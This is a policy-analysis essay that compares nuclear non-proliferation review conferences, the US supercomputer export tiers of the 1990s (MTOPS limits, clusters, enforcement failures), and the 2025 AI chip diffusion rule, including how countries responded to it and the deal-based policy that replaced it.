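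The failed draft also no longer included the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That principle was the standard answer to the fear that the 1995 decision had made the five arsenals permanent. Its omission, even from a draft that failed, suggests how little the nuclear powers wanted to repeat it.

In 2026 the five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled over Ukraine, Iran and one another's arsenals, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. They also weakened a plan to let other members question them about their national reports. Elbahtimy (2026), who was in New York for the last day, writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the final draft limited this questioning to one review cycle and a "private plenary", probably without outside organizations present. Coe and Vaynman's theory depends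 on great powers cooperating to stop other states from getting the bomb, but that year the five cooperated more readily to protect their own position.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the three conferences, and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues. That advice is sensible for Ukraine, because a review conference cannot settle the war, but it is harder to accept for the Middle East, because the promise about that region was part of the deal that made the treaty permanent.

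Six months after the 2026 conference, governments were still divided on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

### A failed conference and a failed treaty

A review conference produces a document but doesn't carry out inspections, and countries remain bound by the treaty if the conference fails. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made this point after the 2026 conference, but she also said it was wrong for the nuclear powers to neglect their own promises and assume that others would keep theirs.

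Experts disagree about how much the document matters. *The False Binary* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, describes one group that sees unanimous adoption as the way members publicly recommit themselves to the bargain, and another that doubts formal outcomes are closely tied to real progress. Elbahtimy calls the second view "self-soothing". He argues that treaties depend on their members' continued acceptance as well as their legal text, and that an unprecedented three failures in a row have weakened the NPT.

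The longer record gives some support to the relaxed view of failed review conferences. Only four of the eleven conferences (1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010) agreed on a full final document. South Africa, China and France all joined the treaty within two years of the failed 1990 conference, while North Korea announced its withdrawal less than three years after the successful one in 2000. These are only a few cases, but they show that a conference's outcome is a poor guide to what governments will do next about nuclear weapons.

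It would be a better sign that the treaty was failing if members gave notice to leave, if more of them shut out inspectors as Iran has done, or if suppliers sold without safeguards. No member has followed North Korea out. Repeated failure endangers the treaty more slowly. Kaplow (2014) argues that governments judge an agreement by its track record, and that this record matters most when each government is giving something up in exchange for similar restraint by others. A government that saw its neighbours preparing to leave would have reason to prepare too, even if it still preferred that everyone stay.

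## Country tiers for supercomputers in the 1990s

In January 1996 the United States sorted the world's countries into four tiers and set a performance limit for most of them, above which American companies needed a licence to sell computers. It then raised the limit for countries such as China and Russia five times in six years as computers got faster. A machine that counted as a supercomputer in 1991 was slower than an ordinary desktop ten years later. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can use the same figure of eight kilograms of plutonium for decades, because that amount is as dangerous today as it was in 1970.

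### Bombs, codes and MTOPS

American officials originally wanted to keep fast computers from rivals because of nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Weapon designers can use these computers to simulate an explosion instead of setting one off. Code-breakers need speed because messages lose their value over time. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, gives the example of an analyst who has to break a key within 24 hours. By the 1990s the American armed forces also used fast computers to design stealth aircraft and detect submarines.

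How much a computer helps a bomb programme depends on what the programme already has. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and that simulations rely on data from real tests. According to GAO, a June 1998 Energy Department study found that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a test ban. India and Pakistan could make better use of them after testing that May, while a country building its first, simple bomb could manage with personal computers. The controls might therefore slow states that already had nuclear weapons, but could do little to keep a new state from getting them.

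The United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. At first they simply kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1990 CoCom, the Western supplier club of the Cold War, adopted a general measure called composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processing unit the formula was:

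MTOPS = R × (1/3 + W/96)

R is the unit's peak rate in millions of operations per second, and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A 64-bit operation therefore counted as one, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as a half. Further rules combined the scores of all the units in a machine.

A seller could calculate the score from the hardware alone, without knowing what programs the buyer would run. But the score measured little besides raw processor speed. It left out the time a machine spent fetching data from memory, for example, and GAO reports that experts who met in 1997 found that real performance differed from the score by a factor of two.

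### The four tiers of 1996

The tiers come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). (The agency became the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002.)

| Tier | Main members | Licence needed above | Usual answer to an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Turkey | No limit | No application needed |
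| 2 | Most of Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia; South Korea, Taiwan, Poland, Hungary | 10,000 MTOPS | Approval |
| 3 | China, Russia and the other former Soviet republics, India, Pakistan, Israel, most Arab states | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military and weapons-related buyers | Approval for civilian buyers, case by case for the others |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria, nearly all computers for the rest | Refusal |

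Under the split in Tier 3, an Indian engineering firm could buy a 5,000 MTOPS workstation without a licence, but an Indian missile laboratory needed one. Sellers had to tell such buyers apart, whereas previously the government had done much of this checking when companies applied for licences. After the change, the number of licences the government issued for fast computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

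According to GAO, officials placed each country by six criteria: its weapon programmes, its membership of nonproliferation regimes, the quality of its export controls, its relations with the United States, any UN sanctions against it, and its licensing history. A government could improve its record on several of these, so the tiers were less rigid than the two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) promoted Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to Tier 1, and Argentina followed in 2000. But the United States alone decided the placements, and a country could not secure good relations with it just by handling technology responsibly. A few placements look careless. Andorra, which lies between France and Spain, was in Tier 3 with China, and the published lists put Laos in both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

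A buyer who needed a licence might also have to accept intrusive conditions, which officials could choose from a list of about thirty in the 1996 rule. Officials could require round-the-clock guards, daily checks of the usage logs, a quarterly audit at the buyer's expense, and security staff to stop any suspicious program while it was running. They could also ban remote terminals outside the building and bar citizens of Tier 4 countries from using the machine.

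This monitoring was much weaker in practice than a nuclear inspection, though it was stricter on paper. Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits, and considered monitoring ultimately the exporter's job. When American officials did visit, they checked that the computer was still there, so they learned very little about what its owner had been calculating.

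### The window between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues argued that a performance limit can work only within a certain range. The bottom of the range is set by the fastest machine that either is sold too widely to track or is already in the countries of concern from sources outside the controls. (India, for example, had built its own PARAM supercomputer.) A limit below that level denies buyers nothing. The top of the range is the lowest performance needed for an important military task that machines below the range cannot do. If the limit were higher, buyers could get machines capable of that task.

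In mid-1995 they put the bottom of the window at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of weapons research tasks that needed about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, that needed about 10,000. The civilian limit of 7,000 in Tier 3 was therefore about as high as it could be without allowing computers that could perform the research tasks.

The bottom of the window rises as companies sell faster machines, and the top falls as programmers find methods that need less computing power for a given task. Goodman and colleagues expected the bottom to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. That would put it above both groups of tasks and close the window, though new tasks that need even more power could reopen it.

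By this reasoning, the limit of 2,000 for military buyers in Tier 3 was unenforceable from the start, because it was less than half the level the study considered uncontrollable. GAO asked officials why they had chosen 2,000, and they could not explain the choice.

GAO also criticized the study, finding no data behind the claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. Through its own inquiries, it found that American companies dominated foreign sales, that their only global competitors were three Japanese firms, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. A Chinese buyer could not easily get a machine above 2,000 MTOPS from a supplier outside the United States.

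The two sides were partly arguing about different things. GAO asked whether foreign companies sold equally good machines. Goodman and colleagues were also worried about American machines, which passed through resellers and often changed hands again after a couple of years. The study had not proved its case for 1995, as GAO said, but it was right about where the technology was heading.

In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They judged that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The machines had many military uses, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible without a machine that exporters could still control.

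### The Russian sales and the 1998 law

The first public failure was an unlicensed sale and had little to do with the pace of technology. In February 1997, Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several American supercomputers (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). Washington had recently refused to let Hewlett-Packard and IBM sell to the same ministry. The new machines came from Silicon Graphics, which had not applied for a licence. Press reports put them at about 4,500 MTOPS, and they were for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

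The company said the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science, but a 1995 Commerce Department directory had listed the customer, an institute, as a designer of nuclear weapons. The government learned of the mistake from the customer's boasting, which makes it even harder to defend a system in which a company that stands to profit decides whether its customer is a civilian.

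IBM computers also reached a second Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and was returned to the United States in November 1997.

That month Congress used the defence authorization act for 1998 to tighten the rules. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* covers 938 proposed exports to buyers the sellers believed were civilian.

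The law sensibly returned to the government the job of deciding who was a civilian. It also required officials to visit every such machine after delivery. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by January 2002 officials were about 700 visits behind, and that some of the computers still awaiting a visit were no longer fast enough to need controls.

### How the limit chased the market

The 1998 law also made the controls slower to change. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS notification level, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected single chips to pass 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer announced in August 1999, exceeded that level. Apple advertised this in a television commercial that showed tanks surrounding the computer.

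In explaining why the limits had to rise, the Bureau admitted that the national security agencies had found no definite line between computers that were useful to a military and those that were not. If so, Goodman and colleagues' window had no clear upper bound, and officials could set the limit only by looking at what was on sale. They did so in August 2000, choosing 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. The government also abolished the separate military limit.

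The table shows how the limit changed. The first two figures are the levels at which a computer counted as a supercomputer. The later figures are the licence limits for civilian buyers in Tier 3 and, from August 2000, for all buyers there. The last column gives the doubling time between one row and the next, calculated as months elapsed × log 2 ÷ log (new limit ÷ old limit).

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Doubling time since the previous row |
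|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 11 months |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 10 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 52 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 10 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 12 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 10 months |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling on average every 15 months. But it stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for the first three and a half years, then doubled nearly five times in the next two and a half. Anyone relying on the limit in early 1999 would have overestimated how advanced a 7,000 MTOPS machine was.

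By 2002 the limit may even have exceeded the performance of widely available computers. The government justified the limit of 190,000 by saying it expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to become common. IT World Canada reports that GAO later surveyed ten companies and found only one with such a machine.

### Clusters

Even a perfectly timed limit would have covered only single machines. In the 1990s engineers learned to link ordinary computers with network cables to share one large calculation. In December 2000 GAO called the control system as a whole ineffective for this reason. The licence limit was 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. At the chip speeds of mid-2000, about 20 ordinary processors added up to that figure. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier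 3 country.

Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A high total performance score also does not help much with a calculation whose parts constantly need one another's results. A determined laboratory could still use clusters, but the work took more time and labour.

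GAO also criticised the president's case for the August 2000 increase. The law required his report to cover all military uses of the computers that the new limit would release from control. An earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 applications that Americans ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report discussed only 22. GAO wanted an expert panel to look for alternatives and collected a dozen ideas of its own, including counting processors, tying the limit to a published list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and fitting exported machines with remote monitors. Most of these ideas did not address clusters. The Commerce and Defense departments said they were already studying the matter, but they provided no evidence when GAO asked for it.

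The tiers mattered much less soon afterwards. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged Tier 2 into Tier 1. President Clinton said he would have liked to end the controls on fast computers, but the 1998 law prevented it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

MTOPS itself lasted a little longer. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it with adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States followed in April 2006. The new formula adds up the processors in a machine:

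APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + …

R is a processor's peak rate for 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which specialise in long lists of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The formula suited the scientific supercomputers of the time, but a cluster of uncontrolled machines was still uncontrolled. It also left out arithmetic on shorter numbers, which AI chips later came to mostly use.

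### Do AI chips repeat the pattern?

The MTOPS formula gives one H100 chip a score of roughly 500 million, about 2,600 times the 2002 limit. There is no reason to think that today's limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP) will go out of date much more slowly. In October 2023 it covered NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, much as an MTOPS limit had once covered an Apple personal computer. NVIDIA then released a slightly slower version for China.

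In 2000 a university department could exceed the supercomputer limit by linking a few dozen processors. Developers of the largest AI models already train them on thousands or tens of thousands of linked chips, so a rival cannot escape the AI chip controls with a roomful of ordinary computers. To match 10,000 H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800, it would need nearly 100,000 chips that score just under 1,600 and so escape both the main limit and the density test. It would also need the electricity and fast connections to make them work together.

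Supply is also easier to watch. The Department of Commerce saw no particular enforcement problem with computer controls as long as they covered only the most advanced models, which a few companies made in small numbers. Very few firms design the leading AI chips and even fewer can manufacture them, but they make them by the million, so some will reach buyers the controls are meant to exclude. Losing a few hundred chips matters much less than losing a few supercomputers did, at least for training, because that is not enough to train the largest models.

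They may be enough to run one, though. A control that works against training can fail against use, so the two bounds have to be argued separately for training and for use. The upper bound is also likely to fall for AI, as it did for older military tasks, when developers learn to get the same result from less computing power.

Officials therefore face the same choice about the 4,800 limit as their predecessors did about 7,000 MTOPS. If they leave it alone, it will in time cover ordinary office machines. If they raise it as the market improves, China will be able to buy better chips too, so the limit will keep China behind but won't permanently deny it any particular level of ability. That lag would have some value to the United States, but officials would have to decide how large it should be. In the 1990s they mostly followed the computer industry's sales forecasts instead.

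## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and its three groups of countries

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected Chinese military and intelligence services to use AI for faster decisions, autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens. The chip controls covered only powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly, so NVIDIA sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test and extended the controls to some forty more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips there.

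Those controls rested on the view that even a few chips were dangerous in certain hands. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau issued in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, dealt with large numbers of chips everywhere else. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country but exempted some buyers. As with the supercomputer tiers of 1996, the terms depended mostly on where the buyer was based. Sellers had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Bureau abandoned the rule that month, so no country reached its cap and the arguments over the rule were about its predicted effects.

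### The three groups

The rule did not use the word "tier", but lawyers and journalists soon called the groups tiers 1, 2 and 3.

| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured allies (tier 1) | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No licence and no cap for companies based there, if they certified that they would not pass the chips on |
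| Middle group (tier 2) | Roughly 150 others, including India, Switzerland, Poland, Israel, Mexico, Brazil, Malaysia and the Gulf states | Approval up to a national cap, then refusal, with separate allowances for small orders and approved operators |
| Arms-embargoed countries (tier 3) | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, plus Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists all 22 embargoed countries. Because the Bureau used an existing list of countries under US arms embargoes, they include Haiti and the Central African Republic, though neither was suspected of planning to train advanced AI models.

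The rule used two criteria to select the 18 allies. Their governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from leaking, and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. Only the first criterion concerns smuggling. The second is closer to a judgement about a country's value as a partner. The rule did not explain how any particular country was assessed against the criteria.

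As under the 2023 controls, a company's home country mattered as well as the location of its data centre, so an Indian company with a data centre in Munich could not use the exemption for allies.

### What the caps would buy

From 2025 to 2027 each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP. This was a total for the whole period, and chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

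790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Buyers who wanted only a few chips could avoid the cap. Each could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

The small-order exemption covered most university and hospital purchases. It could also be used to get around the cap on a large scale, because thirty unrelated companies that each bought their yearly limit would together have more than 50,000 chips. The Bureau added some protections by limiting the exemption to direct sales, requiring each buyer to certify that it was within its limit, and requiring sellers to report any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

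Companies that wanted much more could apply to become approved data-centre operators, which the rule called "validated end users". There were two kinds.

A *national* operator could be based anywhere outside the embargoed countries and needed separate approval for each country where it built. Its allowance grew every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). One country could have several such operators, and their chips did not count against the country's cap.

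A *universal* operator had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. With a single approval it could build anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but only within these limits:

- It could put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power in the middle group.
- It could put no more than 7% in any single middle-group country.
- If it was American, it had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

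An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could place up to 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-group countries and up to 70,000 in any one of them, such as India. It would need at least four middle-group countries to reach the 25% limit.

The cap of 50,000 chips, which got most of the attention, therefore applied to buyers who had not joined the approval programme. The Bureau wrote that it wanted the caps to encourage these buyers to join. A government could also double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the US government assurances about protecting the chips.

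The Bureau estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models and set the national operators' allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind. Unlike the officials who set supercomputer limits in the 1990s, it chose this lag deliberately. It published figures only up to 2027 and planned to review later allowances every year with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

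### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer had not published them and training had taken 10^26 or more operations. Applications from companies based outside the United States and the 18 allies faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau reasoned that after a single theft, a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights could keep using the model's full abilities indefinitely.

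A company based in an allied country could store such weights in a middle-group country if the building met the security standards. The rule added no restrictions on using the most advanced models over the internet, so customers in the middle group could continue to do so. A hospital in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur could have used the same model as one in London, but companies in those two cities would have found it hard to get a copy of the weights.

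The Bureau exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there is little to gain from stealing a model when a better one is freely available. The effective threshold would have risen whenever any developer, including one in China, published an open model better than the existing ones.

The national cap would still have allowed enough chips to train a controlled model. At 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, 50,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in roughly 58 days. The Bureau expected frontier training to grow well beyond that scale, and it barred approved operators from training controlled models in middle-group countries without permission.

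The rule applied even to model weights that had never been in the United States. An Indian company that trained a model above the threshold on controlled American chips would have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to its own office in Brazil, unless an open model was already as good. Few governments would welcome such US control over models their own engineers had made.

### The case for the rule

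*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, argued that the United States should not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The White House wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries, where governments could protect them. It also expected a delay before the most advanced model weights spread more widely, giving researchers time to study the dangers of each generation of models.

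Smuggling was another reason. The Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries where sales needed no licence. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where large orders were going. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips, in case servers meant for a data centre were moved "to another ship" (Reuters' *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports*).

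The rule was also meant to encourage better security by offering access to chips in return. An approved operator had to vet its staff, keep windows out of its server rooms, account for its chips twice a year and hire an accredited auditor every year. A national operator had to give the Bureau a list of its customers and show that it could prove its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between them and trusted servers nearby.

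Some of these conditions did more than guard chips. Approved operators had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in embargoed countries, above all China. One argument for this requirement is security, because a hostile supplier can build weaknesses into its equipment. The requirement would also have kept Chinese competitors out of the largest data centres in the middle group. The Bureau did not treat the two aims as separate, since US law defines American technological leadership as a matter of national security.

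The case is strongest on theft and smuggling. It explains less well why the Bureau drew the line between allies and the middle group where it did. If the concern was that chips might leak to China, the Bureau needed to show that Portugal or Switzerland was a riskier customer than Spain, but it gave no evidence of this in the rule.

### Objections from Europe

The rule split the European Union, placing ten members among the favoured allies and 17 in the middle group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17, which include Austria, Greece, Poland and Portugal. Members of the parliament complained that the split threatened the single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely between all 27 countries.

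On the day of the announcement, two senior members of the European Commission said the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" (Virkkunen and Šefčovič, in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*). They thought all EU countries should be able to buy chips without limits.

Dividing the EU's single market between groups would have been hard to police, because chips can move from Germany to Poland without customs checks. It would also have been insulting to the members placed in the less favoured group. American officials could defend the division by pointing out that EU governments issue export licences individually and that some enforce them better than others.

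*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, warned that the restrictions could hold back Poland's digital strategy and discourage companies based in the favoured countries from building data centres in Poland. It also expected tension within the EU. Poland is in NATO and hosts American troops, so its exclusion from the favoured group is hard to defend as a judgement about loyalty.

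Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said the categories were difficult to understand and asked whether the reason was security or a wish to slow Swiss development (Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*). The rule's text did not include the reason. Most EU members were in the same group as Switzerland, but CH++, a Swiss organization that promotes science and technology, wrongly claimed in *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential* that almost all other European countries had unrestricted access.

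Switzerland had less reason to complain about the size of its cap. According to Swissinfo, the country's Alps supercomputer uses 10,752 NVIDIA chips. Each has about the same score as an H100, so a machine that size would use a little over a fifth of the cap. CH++ answered that the 20 largest Swiss companies alone could easily use 60% of it. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs an AI centre at a Swiss university, was more worried about uncertainty. His centre was already trying to estimate its needs for the next five years, which he said was impossible without knowing whether its orders would arrive.

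Switzerland hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, to help it regain full access to AI chips, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

### Objections from India and Malaysia

India objected to getting the same cap as every other country in the group. The cap allowed Malta about one H100 for every 11 people and India one for every 29,000. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) summarizes an April 2025 meeting of Indian and American officials, companies and researchers, who accepted the aim of stopping chip trafficking but wanted the caps to reflect a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States. They also saw a contradiction in American policy, because the rule would have limited the building of American AI infrastructure in India, which President Trump and Prime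 Minister Modi had promised two months earlier to speed up.

An executive at the meeting warned that with newer chips the cap would fall to roughly 17,000. The allowed computing power would stay the same, because the cap limits total computing power and 17,000 chips that are each about three times as powerful as an H100 can do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s. The real difficulty was that demand was growing while the cap would stay fixed until the end of 2027.

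The Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) responds to fears of a chip shortage in India. It notes that a single approved Indian operator could in theory own 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2027, three times the size of Colossus, which the institute describes as the world's largest public AI cluster at the time. India's existing AI infrastructure was modest and far from that limit. But the operator would need Washington's approval, and the guidelines also required an arrangement between the two governments, so access to that many chips depended on India's good relations with the United States.

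Malaysia, which was building data centres quickly, reacted mildly. Its deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said in January that existing data centres would not suffer and that the government would wait and see (The Star, *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres*, 2025). A month later he expected difficulties for AI data centres, but not for the wider industry (Bernama, *Malaysia's AI Data Centre Development To Be Impacted By Recent US Restrictions*, 2025). This mild reaction is poor evidence that Malaysia thought the rule fair, because it had reasons to avoid a public quarrel: it hoped for American investment, and Washington suspected it of letting chips through to China.

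### NVIDIA's objections

The angriest response came from NVIDIA, an American company, which called the rule "misguided." It said that officials had drafted the rule in secret, and that the rule would do nothing for American security and would control technology already found in gaming computers. According to Fortune (2025), NVIDIA earned more abroad than in the United States and had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle.

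The point about gaming computers was misleading. Some gaming chips exceeded the performance threshold, but companies needed no licence to sell chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, except to the embargoed countries. The charge of secrecy was partly fair. The White House said officials had spent ten months talking to companies, allies and members of Congress, but the Bureau published the rule in final form before inviting public comments.

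NVIDIA's commercial argument was better. If American companies could not sell enough chips to the middle group, buyers there would have reason to look elsewhere, and American influence over them would shrink. In early 2025 no other country made comparable chips in large numbers, so the United States could have kept the caps for a while without losing many buyers. How long depended on how quickly Chinese companies caught up.

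### Compared with the nuclear treaty

The rule and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both put states in classes, but they handled nearly everything else differently.

| Question | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who drew the line? | The United States and the Soviet Union, in talks with other states | The United States, after private consultations |
| Could a state move up? | No | Yes, if Washington agreed |
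| What did the lower class get? | Help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament talks | A ration of chips, and more for those that met the security conditions |
| Who could inspect? | The IAEA, an international agency | The US Commerce Department, with private auditors |
| How could the line change? | By an amendment that any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty could block | By a new American regulation |

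Countries in the middle group had less say over the rule than the states that negotiated the treaty had over its terms. They could send the Bureau a comment, as any member of the public could, but they had no agreement to reject and could only decline the chips.

The rule was better than the treaty at letting countries improve their position. India could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington, and its companies could qualify for much more. But the rule set out no procedure for joining the 18 favoured allies, so the United States still decided at its own discretion which countries entered the top class.

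The middle group got something in return that was easier to measure than anything in the treaty. A country could count 50,000 chips, but nobody can say exactly what the "fullest possible" exchange of nuclear technology requires. The rule, however, had no equivalent of Article VI, the treaty's promise to negotiate on disarmament, and the United States accepted no limit on the size of the models it trained. The only large restriction on American companies, the requirement to keep half their computing power in the United States, added to the American advantage.

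Inspection under the rule was in one respect more even than nuclear inspection. American operators that wanted universal approval had to meet the same security standards as foreign operators and let officials review their records on site, while nuclear-weapon states choose which of their plants to offer the IAEA. But the inspectors under the rule worked for the United States, which had sorted countries into groups and whose companies sold the chips, and no other country could check what went on in an American data centre.

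Because the treaty's cutoff date is fixed, every member at least knows where it stands, whereas the rule's groups could change in weeks, for better or worse. If either government ended their arrangement, the Bureau could revoke the approval of every national operator in that country, including those that had already built their data centres.

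## What replaced the diffusion rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The research firm Kharon reports that the department also complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Guidance issued the same day focused more narrowly on China. One notice warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules.

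The replacement took 18 months and was 132 pages long. Until then the old rule stayed in the regulations, and companies had to judge how far they could rely on a press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO in November 2025 to decide whether the press release was a rule. If it was, the department should have submitted it to Congress, which could have voted it down.

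The department sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The hardware site 3DTested reported that the draft would have based licence terms on the size of the planned data centre, with easier treatment for orders of up to 1,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. An official told Reuters that the replacement was never more than an early draft, though the department had submitted it as a final rule.

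### Deals in place of tiers

With no general rule it was willing to enforce, the Trump administration negotiated with buyers one at a time. It began in the Gulf, in the same week as the May announcement. The United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed to build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The diffusion rule's basic cap for the country had been about 50,000 H100s over three years, though approved operators could have brought in many more.

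In return, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own and to tighten its controls on re-exports. The chips arrived more slowly than the announcement suggested. The Commerce Department did not approve sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, until November 2025. It allowed each company to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so either approval alone exceeded the old national cap.

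The administration also reopened sales to China, which the diffusion rule had left under a presumption of denial. In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from slower chips designed for the Chinese market. In December, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, and that the government would take 25%.

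The Bureau of Industry and Security turned this into a licensing policy with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved chips about as powerful as the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The policy caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. Sellers must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

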